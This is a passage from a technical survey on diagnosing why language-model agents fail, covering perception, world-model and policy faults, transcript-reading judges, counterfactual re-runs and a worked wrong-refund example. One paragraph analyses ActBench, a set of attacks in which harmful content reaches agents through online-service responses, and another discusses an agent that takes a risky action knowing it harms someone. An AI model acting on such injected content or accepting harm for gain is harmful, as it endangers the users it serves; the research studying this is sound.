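The harness can greatly affect an agent's performance. *PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on household tasks in simulated apartments. On a subset of 45 tasks, an agent built on the language model GPT-5.2 succeeded 74% of the time. Without the running summary of its progress, it succeeded 38% of the time and kept returning to steps it had already finished. With a raw list of past actions in place of the summary, it succeeded 62% of the time. Removing the summary lowered the success rate by 36 points, more than the difference between the best and worst of seven models on the full benchmark (82.3% and 53.7%).

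PRISM also shows that an ambiguous instruction can look like a model error. When a simulated user says "I'm tired", the agent has to find a bed and fails if it goes to the sofa. Lim and colleagues classify this failure as hallucination, but a tired person might well want the sofa, so the wording of the request is at least part of the cause.

Two classifications from 2026 divide failures differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten failure modes under reasoning, control flow and action. It usefully separates information missing from the model's input from information the model overlooked. Its "action mismatch", an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning, is close to a pure policy fault. Other modes describe symptoms. For example, a "step loop", in which the agent repeats earlier steps without reason, could come from a bad policy, but in PRISM it appeared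 when the experimenters removed the summary.

*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv et al., 2026) divides an agent into a policy and a harness with planning, action and memory components. Its "policy" is the whole language model, including how it reads and what it takes to be true. Another language model examines failed runs, attributes the failures to the three harness components and then revises those components. As in Sharma's payment simulation, the diagnosis is limited to the listed candidates, so this step can attribute a failure only to planning, action or memory, even if the agent's model misread a tool result.

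### Replacing what the agent perceives

PRISM normally gives the agent a correct list of the objects in view. When Lim and colleagues had a vision model produce the list instead, success on the 45 tasks fell from 74.0% to 62.0%, or by only five or six tasks. The vision model only had to name the types of object, and the simulator supplied the exact items, so an agent that relied entirely on its own vision would probably do worse.

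Randomly deleting 40% of the objects from the true list reduced success slightly less, to 64.0%. Lim and colleagues explain that the vision model tended to miss the objects that mattered, such as the refrigerator in a task that required one. The average error rate of perception is therefore a poor predictor of how many failures perception causes.

The agent failed about a quarter of the tasks even with the true list, whereas people failed 8% of the same tasks. Missed objects can't explain these failures, but they may not all be policy faults, because the agent still had to read the list, track its progress and work out what the user wanted. On the full benchmark, also with true lists, GPT-5.2 completed 91.7% of tasks with explicit instructions, 80.0% of long tasks and 72.2% of tasks with vague requests. Interpreting the request therefore seems to be a larger problem than finding named objects.

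*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with agents that control household devices. The agent receives an image of the room and a recording of a request such as "Turn that off", which the user may say while pointing at a device. It can call tools that estimate, for example, where a sound comes from or which way a person is facing. The table gives results in percent for one model, Qwen3-Omni-Think, in simulated homes.

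| Perception tools | Right device | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary tools | 65.8 | 47.1 |
| Tools that return the truth | 69.5 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary tools, with guidance on which to use next | 70.9 | 54.1 |

Replacing the tools' estimates with the truth raised goal accuracy by only four points. Ordinary tools with guidance did better, so part of the problem was how the agent gathered and combined evidence. The experiment doesn't put an upper limit on the benefit of better perception, because the true values reached the agent only when it called a tool, and the model still interpreted the image and speech itself.

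Many of the remaining failures came after the agent had identified the right device. Across the whole benchmark, the model without tools reached the goal in 72.8% of the episodes in which it chose the right device and 1.3% of those in which it chose the wrong one. For an agent that chooses the right device in 69.5% of episodes, these rates predict a goal accuracy of about 51%, which is what Jung and colleagues measured with the true tools. If the model always chose the right device, goal accuracy would be about 73%, so roughly a quarter of requests would still fail. This estimate assumes that devices that are hard to identify are no harder to operate than the others.

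An agent can also choose the wrong device because it skipped a check, which isn't a perception error. Some agents attributed a refrigerator's alarm to a microwave, because microwaves often beep, without checking whether either alarm was on. Others had to find a device in "my room" but never looked up the household's members. A score for "right device" doesn't separate these errors from misheard sounds.

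*Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) kept the model's perception and replaced what came after it. The task was to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks, using front and side photographs of the starting and target arrangements. In one set of scenes, a single photograph could not show whether a block rested on the visible block below it or on a block hidden behind that one.

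When Gemma-4-31B did the whole task, 1% of its plans worked. When it combined the photographs into one description and conventional software did the planning, none worked. When it only described the stacks in each photograph, and software did the combining and planning, 97% worked. This points to a fault in the combining step, which belongs to the world model. In scenes with 100 blocks, the fault lay in perception, because the model's descriptions captured only about 10% of the block placements and even this last method never succeeded.

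Describing a single photograph is easier than describing all the views while also combining them and planning. The 97% therefore shows that the model can describe each view well enough, but not that it does so during the full task.

### The belief–action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to measure how far each action departs from the best one given the agent's own beliefs and values, whereas success rates summarize many runs together.

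Okcu and colleagues' agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text characters. It has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it receives the whole grid and is told whether it holds the key, but it gets no record of earlier moves. It reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs, and also made the model choose an action before reasoning.

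The agent's beliefs were estimated with probes trained to read its position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open from the network's activations. Multiplying the three sets of probabilities and ruling out impossible combinations gave $\hat{q}(s)$, the estimated probability that the agent assigns to each state $s$.

To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to values that would explain them. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $g$ be the value of a state. The method assumes that the agent chooses $a$ with probability

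$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp g(T(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp g(T(s,a'))}$$

and fits $g$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The regret of an action is the value lost by not taking the best action. In the formulas below, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states in $\hat{q}$. The expected regret $\Delta$ of the chosen action $a_t$ compares it with the best action in each possible state:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_a g(T(s,a))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(T(s,a_t))\bigr].$$

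An agent that is unsure of its state can't choose a different action for each possibility. Adding and subtracting the value of the best single action gives an exact split, $\Delta=R+I$, where

$$R=\max_a\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(T(s,a_t))\bigr],$$

$$I=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_a g(T(s,a))\bigr]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr].$$

$R$ is the belief–action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the action that is best given its belief. $I$ is the value of perfect state information, which is how much the agent could gain by learning the true state before it chooses.

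Suppose an agent's belief assigns 60% probability to cell A and 40% to cell B. Moving up is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while moving right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. Moving up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 and moving right 0.4. An agent that knew the cell could always get 1. If the agent moves right, its expected regret is 0.6, of which 0.2 is the belief–action gap (0.6 − 0.4) and 0.4 is the value of information (1 − 0.6). If it moves up, the gap is zero and only the 0.4 remains.

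The next table gives averages before and after reasoning for all decisions, for decisions where every probe was correct both times, and for states the probes had not seen in training. Entropy measures how spread out the estimated belief is.

| Decisions | Expected regret $\Delta$ | Gap $R$ | Value of information $I$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 | 1.494 |
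| All, after reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 | 2.085 |
| Probes correct, before reasoning | 0.676 | 0.514 | 0.163 | 1.106 |
| Probes correct, after reasoning | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.266 | 1.811 |
| Unseen states, before reasoning | 0.700 | 0.316 | 0.384 | 2.788 |
| Unseen states, after reasoning | 0.670 | 0.199 | 0.472 | 3.020 |

The gap shrinks after reasoning in all three groups, although the estimated belief becomes less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the agent's estimate of its state more precise.

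Okcu and colleagues warn, with good reason, that their measurements alone don't identify the cause of each failure, so $R$ isn't necessarily the policy's share of the blame, and $I$ isn't necessarily the share of perception and the world model.

The uncertainty in $\hat{q}$ may come from the probes rather than the agent. The prompt contains the complete grid, so the agent doesn't need to guess its position. Yet on unseen states, the position probe identified the exact cell only 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. A large $I$ could therefore result from the probe's errors in decoding position.

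The method fits the values to the agent's own actions, so a consistently bad policy can look rational. If an agent always walked away from the goal, the method would tend to assign higher values to cells further away, and the gap would be small. The fitted values also predict behaviour poorly. They predicted 29.2% of actions in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so the smaller gap after reasoning may partly reflect the better fit.

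Asking the model about the grid gives more direct evidence. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. These look like policy faults, but the answers came from separate runs, in which the model may have retrieved information that it did not use in the original choice.

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at many points and asked for an action and six facts about the current state. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one answer became correct or incorrect in only 14 of these cases, so corrected beliefs explain few of the changes. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In the other 95, at least one answer was wrong before or after the change, so a misreading may have contributed.

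### Right facts, wrong action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked such questions on a much larger scale and without estimating hidden beliefs or values. They tested 17 fast systems that choose an action from a list in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, and compared them with a reasoning model, GPT-6.1.

For each of 19,663 situations, a system received the goal, the history and all permitted actions. It had to choose the next action and answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. It answered each question without seeing its other answers. The situations came from text-based games, customer service, web browsing, coding and other tool use. Li and colleagues determined the correct actions using only information available to the agent, which avoids the problem with CanTest's all-knowing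 planning expert.

The table gives results in percent for GPT-6.1 and four of the fast systems.

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong | Share of errors with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 80.9 |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 73.1 |
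| Torchcast-27B | 60.4 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 78.7 |
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 49.2 |

The stronger systems rarely misread a situation, and most of their errors followed correct answers to every factual question. Misreading still seems to matter more than it appears to from the last column. GPT-6.1's error rate was about 10% when all its answers were right and 30% when at least one was wrong. It answered every question correctly in 94.3% of situations, so about 94% of its errors would fall in those situations if misreading had no effect on its choices. The actual share was 85.2%.

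The systems' errors also clustered in the same situations. In 141 situations, all 14 of the more capable fast systems answered every factual question correctly but chose a wrong action. Li and colleagues estimated that there would be none if each system's failures were spread randomly among situations of the same kind. GPT-6.1 chose a correct action in 40% of the 141 situations.

These situations are probably hard for a shared reason, but the 14 systems don't provide independent evidence of that. At least six of them are versions of the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, and may have inherited its weaknesses. Some of the apparent errors may also come from answer keys that are too strict. GPT-6.1 sometimes answered correctly and then took an action that was marked wrong. Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of these actions and found that 34% to 96% of them were optimal, depending on the game.

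Correct answers also can't point to a decision fault if the questions leave out something that the decision needs. Li and colleagues give a test for this. Take a group $S$ of situations that have the same goal and rules and share the same correct answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of correct actions in situation $s$. The questions are sufficient for that group only if

$$\bigcap_{s\in S}G(s)\neq\emptyset,$$

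that is, if at least one action is correct in every situation in the group. Suppose the goal is to put a clean cup on the table. The agent is holding a cup in two situations, but it has washed the cup in only one of them. A question about what the agent is holding has the same answer in both, yet the agent should go to the table in one and to the sink in the other, so that answer can't determine the action.

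Proving that the questions are sufficient is hard in ordinary situations, so Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which they were. Each contained an ordered list of four rules, and the agent had to apply the first rule whose condition held, or take a default action if none did. The history established the four facts needed to apply the rules and four irrelevant ones.

The system JEV answered almost all questions about the relevant facts correctly. It always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts, but did so only 79.1% of the time when given the history. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised that to 96.8%. In most of its errors, it skipped an earlier rule in favour of a later one that also applied, or acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant.

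Li and colleagues treat this as a failure to use facts that the system had read. JEV could retrieve each fact when asked but did not reliably combine them when choosing. On the three-way division, this could equally be a world-model fault, because the policy worked once it received the complete state. GPT-6.1 succeeded 92.8% of the time with the history, but its errors point to a different problem, misreading. In 60 of the 86 errors, it had also answered at least one relevant question wrongly.

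Errors are easier to attribute to the policy in a set of household tasks, where JEV chose correctly 71.6% of the time. Adding the facts a planner would need raised this by 5.3 points, whereas stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to the sink, raised it by 16.3 points. Choosing sub-goals is part of planning, so the larger gain favours a policy fault.

The customer-service tests come closest to changing only one fact. Li and colleagues edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different tool call. Four strong systems answered every question about the edited records correctly, but across 83 matched cases they switched to a different call only 22% to 57% of the time, depending on the system.

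## Reading an agent's transcript versus re-running the agent

Li and colleagues built the test situations themselves, so they could edit one field in a customer's record and ask for the next tool call again. After an ordinary failure, an engineer usually starts with a transcript of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. She can have a language model read it and name the step that went wrong, or she can restore the run to an earlier point, change one thing and let the agent continue. Re-running the agent is more work, but it tests whether the change makes a difference.

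### How accurately judges read transcripts

In the 2025 Who&When study, Zhang and colleagues had language models judge 184 annotated failures. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. The experts who annotated the failures were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, but that can't explain why the judges missed more than 85% of the decisive steps.

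Part of the problem was that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt and history it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with complete records and a working copy of each system. The table shows how often a judge that could look things up in the record agreed with the expert labels.

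| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The judge also received the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy with the complete record fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

Re-running seems to add little here, though the comparison is hardly a fair test of it. The figures for the separate systems correspond to 67 correct steps out of 220 without re-running and 73 with it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the judge altered the input at a suspected step and then observed only three further steps, which often won't show whether the task would have succeeded. Experts had also decided in advance which step was correct, so a re-run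 that revealed a different cause would have counted as a mistake.

Early errors are especially hard to find by reading. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad division of the task may cause no visible trouble until much later. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) noticed that judges often mistake a passed-on error for its source, blaming agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, where an earlier mistake first becomes visible. An observer of the failed overtake in Apollo might have made the same mistake.

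In Xia and colleagues' method, AgentLocate, a judge proposes an agent and a step. Three evaluators with different prompts then examine the same log and vote, weighting each vote by the evaluator's stated confidence. The judge is afterwards trained on the evaluators' assessments. On the part of Who&When with automatically generated agent teams, the best version identified the correct agent in 69.05% of runs and the correct step in 38.10%. On the hand-built systems, whose runs average 50 steps, it identified the correct agent in 62.5% of runs but the correct step in only 16.7%.

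The first pair of percentages corresponds to 29 and 16 correct answers in 42 test cases, so the 95% interval for step accuracy runs from about 25% to 53%. That pair is also the best result from eight combinations of model and reading method, so it somewhat overstates accuracy. However, both studies used older models, such as GPT-4o, and current models may well read transcripts more accurately.

### What a high score can come from

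*Who&When Pro*, the successor dataset, was made by inserting errors into successful runs, so its labels rest on an experiment rather than on expert opinion. It contains 12,326 failures. *ReCast* lists 18 kinds of error in the dataset, including errors of perception, reasoning, planning and action.

Reports of how well judges do on this dataset seem to conflict. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". But in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), three general-purpose models found only 56% to 59% of the errors inserted into 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games.

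Xu and Gao also trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step without using the task or any other step. It found the error in all 311 runs. On 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, it found 95.2% of the errors from the agent's written reasoning alone. In one ALFAgent run, the agent says that a book is ready to be placed, which is wrong only because an earlier step records that the book was not there. The classifier can't compare steps, so it must have recognised the inserted error by its wording.

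ALFAgent's runs contain an even simpler clue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error, so the last step with reasoning is the error. Xu and Gao trained four judges on the dataset's labels, and all four scored between 99.7% and 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while judges not trained on the labels lost at most 9. The reported saturation may therefore come from trained methods that rely on such clues.

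A judge's performance on inserted errors can also be a misleading guide to its performance on natural ones. On AFTraj, a dataset with both, the word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. But the classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. GPT-4.1 is clearly the better choice for an engineer with a natural failure, despite the equal totals. The inserted and natural errors come from different kinds of task, so how the errors arose may not explain the whole difference.

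A judge can score well without reading the transcript. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step as the decisive one is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. On failures whose decisive step had been confirmed by replay, this rule did little better than chance.

### Why a transcript can't isolate a cause

To claim that an outdated note caused an error, we have to know what the agent would have done without the note. A transcript records only what the agent did when the note was present, and better judges and cleaner datasets would not remove that limit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, at Salesforce, therefore argue that labels assigned by reading finished transcripts can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it.

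Suppose a judge finds an outdated note in 80 of 100 failed runs. If 80 of 100 successful runs also contain one, the notes may be harmless. Even if outdated notes are rarer in successful runs, they may not cause the failures, because longer runs contain more notes and also give the agent more chances to make other mistakes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content reached the agent in a response from an online service, rather than in a local file or the agent's memory. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share among successful attacks is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to online services. After adjustment for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for online services, with an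 interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so there was no clear difference.

Their proposed standard is that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should freeze the run at some point, alter only that part of the history and let the same agent continue. They describe four useful alterations:

- correcting the errors in the history
- keeping the words but attributing them to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself
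- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error or an outdated value where there was none

Each alteration tests a different explanation. An agent might fail because a note is false, because it trusts its own notes too much, or because its history is too long. The source of a statement can matter. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moving identical false claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from a user, tool or memory changed the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

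The argument is sound, but it doesn't make transcripts useless. When an ordinary program stops because of a typo in a file path, a programmer can usually tell from the code what the correct path would have done. Nobody can yet predict a language model's response to an altered note with that confidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp don't measure how often judges' attributions are wrong, and they accept log-reading methods that have been validated on failures whose causes are known from such experiments.

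### Changing one thing and letting the agent continue

*DoVer* (2025) tests a judge's attribution by editing a plan or message at the suspected step, resuming the run from a saved checkpoint and checking whether the agents now succeed or make more progress. If the repair fails, the attribution may be wrong, or the agents may have ignored the edit. DoVer therefore checks whether they followed it, but both this check and the assessment of partial progress rely on another language model's judgement. The experiments covered web research and mathematics problems.

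REFLECT, a method by Lin and colleagues, adds a repair message to a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. A message containing useful advice might make a failed run succeed even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong, so Lin and colleagues also tested two controls, an uninformative message and a repair at the wrong step. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the agent ran at temperature 0 for the real repairs and 0.2 for the controls. Temperature sets how random a model's word choices are, so the real repairs and the controls differed in more than the message.

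*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with each of $K$ corrections proposed by a language model and re-executes everything after it. The step's score is

$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i)=\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\mathbb{I}\bigl[\text{the run succeeds with correction } s_i'^{(k)}\bigr],$$

which is 1 if at least one correction works and 0 otherwise. This suits a deterministic agent but can give too much credit when the outcome is partly chance. If an agent would succeed on 20% of retries anyway, five useless corrections have a 67% chance ($1-0.8^5$) of producing at least one success.

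Shah's Causal Agent Replay avoids this problem because it estimates probabilities. It can have the model decide a step again, or it can replace the action, what the agent observed, the agent's history or the model that makes the choice. Replacing the last three is most useful for telling components apart. Shah validated the method on two artificial causal models in which the right answer was known, so we don't yet know how accurate it is on real agents.

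Canale and Soulis measure the effect of chance directly. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A second model reads a failed run, picks a step $t$ and proposes one replacement action $a'$. The simulator restores the run to that step and the original agent continues from there five times. For comparison, the agent also continues five times after its own original action $a_t$. The score is the difference between the two success rates. If $n(a)$ of the five continuations succeed after action $a$, it equals

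$$\frac{n(a')-n(a_t)}{5}.$$

Grok 4.7 had the largest gain of 13 recent models, raising the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired. The shortcut of choosing the last step does well on labelled datasets, but when Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene there, its score fell by 17.1 points.

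This is encouraging compared with step accuracies of about a third, but the task is different because any repair that works counts as correct, whichever step an expert would have chosen. Canale and Soulis also selected failures that recurred and that the agent rarely escaped by itself. This makes a repair's effect easier to measure, but it means the results don't cover one-off failures.

Hindsight probably helped too. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished runs, but it scored 14.5 points lower when it had to supervise the same runs live, without knowing whether they would fail. As a supervisor, it could also intervene only before irreversible actions.

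*AgenTracer* (2025) combines re-running with reading. It replaces agents' actions with correct ones to find the decisive step, labels over 2,000 failures using this method and inserted faults, and trains a small model to read new logs. Xu and Gao's results are a reason to test such a model on failures from other sources, since a model trained on good labels can still learn the wrong clues.

Altering one step and re-running the agent from there also changes the prompts, tool results and coordination that follow. These changes are part of the effect an investigator wants to measure, though Xia and colleagues object that they can make verdicts unstable. If the changes vary a lot between runs, she needs more runs.

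### When a restored run differs from the original

All these methods assume that the restored run is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated tool-use environment. To examine the environment alone, they replaced the language model with a fixed program that always made the correct next call and repeated any call that failed. They made the tools fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time.

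For each of 24 states, they restored byte-identical snapshots and compared the continuations with an uninterrupted run that used the same seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the continuations differed.

| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
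| Restored copy with the uninterrupted run | 9 | 20 |
| The same, after also restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Final result, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots did not record how many random numbers the run had already used. If every restored run starts the same random sequence from the beginning, the restored runs will match one another but not the original. An engineer who only checks that the restored runs agree with one another would miss the problem.

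The final result never changed, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. A language-model agent might respond to an error message by giving up or trying something else, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much that would affect the result. Their test shows that engineers can't assume a restoration is faithful, though earlier studies may still have reached correct conclusions.

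Other restoration faults can be just as easy to miss. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the database files, but the program kept using old data in its memory and gave no error message. They noticed only because they had checked the restored data against the original.

The safest check is to compare a restored, unedited run with the original. None of the earlier papers that Pakhomov and Nijkamp list, including DoVer, REFLECT and Shah's, reports how often the two runs agree. Canale and Soulis make this check by repeating every recorded action to rebuild each state, and they proceed only if every observation is identical to the original. This is possible because their simulator is deterministic.

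How faithful the restoration must be depends on the question. An investigator needs the same random draws to find out whether this run would have succeeded with a different note. To find out how much the note changes the probability of failure, she needs only enough continuations that follow the same probabilities as the original system. If all her groups start from the same slightly inaccurate snapshot, comparing them is still fair, but the result may apply to a slightly different situation from the one in which the agent failed.

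With commercial models, the statistical question may be the only one that can be answered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its answers. Four pairs is a very small sample, but language models' answers are known to vary with the hardware and with how many requests a server handles at once.

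### What re-running costs and where it is impossible

Reading a transcript takes much less compute than re-running the agent. In Canale and Soulis's tests, a failed run had 66 steps on average, and its transcript took up about 14,000 tokens (word fragments), which a judge can read in one request. Re-running the agent ten times from a suspected step in the middle takes roughly 330 more steps, each with its own request to a model. This is practical for a serious failure, but not for every bad run in a large service.

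Preparing a system for re-runs can take more work than the re-runs themselves. *DoVer* reports that adding checkpoints to an existing agent framework took considerable engineering work. Adding them would be harder still in systems whose agents act at the same time or whose coordination software can't be inspected, because there may be no clear point to stop and save everything.

Some runs can't be repeated. A bank may have completed a transfer, a website may have changed, or the provider may have withdrawn the model. Engineers can run the agent on a copy of the company's systems and replay recorded responses from outside the company. But the recordings are reliable only while the agent does what it did before. If it asks a customer a new question, for example, nobody knows what the customer would have answered.

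In such cases, a judge's reading may be the best evidence available. An engineer can treat it as a hypothesis and choose repairs that would be worthwhile even if it were wrong, such as a confirmation step before large refunds. She can also look for similar failures in a test system, where re-running is possible.

### A component test for a wrong refund

Replacing an agent's action, as Canale and Soulis do, can't show which component was at fault, because the right action corrects the run whether the agent misread a tool result, relied on a false note or chose badly. To separate these explanations, an investigator has to change what the agent reads or remembers and then let it choose its own action.

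Suppose an online shop's agent refunds the wrong customer. A note it wrote a month ago lists order 318 under account 4417, but the order has since moved to account 5820. Before paying, the agent looked up the order and received a long record that gives the current account near the end. It then sent the money to 4417. It may have misread the record (perception), relied on the outdated note (world model), or identified the right account and still picked the wrong one (policy).

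An engineer restores the run to the moment after the lookup, in a copy of the shop's systems where no money moves. She runs 20 continuations in each of four groups and counts the refunds that go to the wrong customer. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Wrong refunds out of 20 | Reduction in failure rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – |
| The lookup result gives the current account on its own in the first line | 15 | 5 | −21 to 30 |
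| The note gives account 5820 | 3 | 65 | 35 to 80 |
| A different model chooses from the same text | 14 | 10 | −17 to 35 |

The intervals come from a standard method for small samples. Let $p_0$ be the failure rate without a change and $p_1$ the rate with one. Each rate has its own 95% interval (the Wilson interval), from $l_0$ to $u_0$ and from $l_1$ to $u_1$. The interval for the reduction $d=p_0-p_1$ then runs from

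$$d-\sqrt{(p_0-l_0)^2+(u_1-p_1)^2}\quad\text{to}\quad d+\sqrt{(u_0-p_0)^2+(p_1-l_1)^2}.$$

For the corrected note, the rates are 0.80 (interval 0.58 to 0.92) and 0.15 (0.05 to 0.36). The lower limit for the difference between them is $0.65-\sqrt{0.22^2+0.21^2}\approx0.35$, and the upper limit is $0.65+\sqrt{0.12^2+0.10^2}\approx0.80$.

The engineer needs the unedited group because the agent sometimes gets the refund right without any repair. It did so in 4 of 20 unedited continuations, so the engineer can't attribute all 17 successes in the corrected group to the corrected note.

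The result suggests that the stored belief caused most of the wrong refunds, since correcting the note prevented most of them while the model and the lookup result stayed the same. Making the lookup result unmistakable had little effect, so misreading it was probably not the main problem. The other model mostly made the same mistake when given the same text, which suggests that the mistake comes from the text rather than from a peculiarity of the first model.

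The engineer should compare the groups directly, because the three effects could still be similar even though one interval excludes zero and the other two include it. The failure rate with the corrected note was 60 percentage points lower than with the clearer lookup result (interval 30 to 77) and 55 points lower than with the other model (25 to 73). Both differences are large even at the low ends of their intervals.

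A smaller perception fault is still possible, because the interval for the clearer lookup result extends to 30 points. Narrowing it to about 10 points on either side would take roughly 130 continuations per group.

The corrected note also gives the agent the answer, so an agent that could not read the lookup result at all would still succeed. The engineer can check for this by deleting the note instead of correcting it. If wrong refunds stay rare, the false note was causing them. If they become common again, the agent can't reliably find the account in the lookup result, and the corrected note was compensating for that.

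The agent followed a month-old note in most continuations, even with an unmistakable lookup result. The harness may present all notes as verified facts, or the model may give its own notes too much weight. The engineer could keep the note's wording but label it as an old message from another agent, one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's four alterations. If the wrong refunds then become rare, the engineer needs to fix how the note is presented as well as its content.

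Running the agent with the other model is the weakest of the tests. Changing the model affects how the agent reads the text and what it infers, as well as how it chooses an action, so the test doesn't isolate the policy. Two models can also share a policy flaw, such as paying without checking when two account numbers conflict. Their failure rates would then be similar even though both policies were at fault.

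The test also doesn't show how the note came to be wrong, because the restored state begins after the agent wrote it. The note may have been correct when the agent wrote it, or the agent may have misread an earlier record. To find out, the engineer would have to examine the lookup from a month ago or restart the agent from before that lookup. She would also need an earlier starting point if the agent had already acted on the note, for instance by changing the order's account in the database. If she corrected only the note, it would conflict with the database, which would still be wrong, and the agent might never face that conflict in practice.

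Finally, all 80 continuations start from the same incident, so the intervals account for chance in how the agent continues, but not for differences between customers, orders and notes. The engineer should repeat the test on several other wrong refunds before rebuilding the agent's memory.

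## False belief or bad choice when the agent's own account is in doubt

The engineer investigating the wrong refund could test the agent's false belief because the agent had written it down in a note. Often a belief appears only in an agent's reasoning or its answers to questions, and these may not match the belief that guides its actions. An investigator may then be unable to tell whether the agent knows it is doing harm.

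### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Suppose an agent takes a risky action whenever

$$p\,w<g,$$

where $p$ is the probability it assigns to harming someone, $w$ is the weight it gives that harm, and $g$ is what it gains. Let the gain be 2. An agent with $p=0.01$ and $w=100$ acts, because the product is 1. An agent with $p=1$ and $w=1$ also acts, for the same reason. If the harm is in fact certain, the first agent has a false belief, which is a world-model fault. The second has a correct belief and cares too little, which is a policy fault. Their logs look the same.

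Evidence of the harm can distinguish the two agents. If it raises the first agent's probability of harm to 1, the expected harm rises to 100 and the agent stops. The second agent already assigned a probability of 1, so it carries on.

This works only if the evidence changes the belief enough. The first agent stops once $p$ reaches $g/w=0.02$, so it needs evidence that is only about twice as likely when the harm is real as when it isn't. An agent with the same weight that starts at $p=0.0001$ needs evidence that is about 200 times as likely. If the evidence is weaker than that, the agent carries on and looks indifferent. An agent that explains evidence away also looks indifferent, however strong the evidence is.

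The same problem limits inverse reinforcement learning, which Okcu and colleagues used to measure the belief–action gap. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys it alongside a similar method from economics. Both methods assume that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs, and with either method, many reward functions can fit the same choices.

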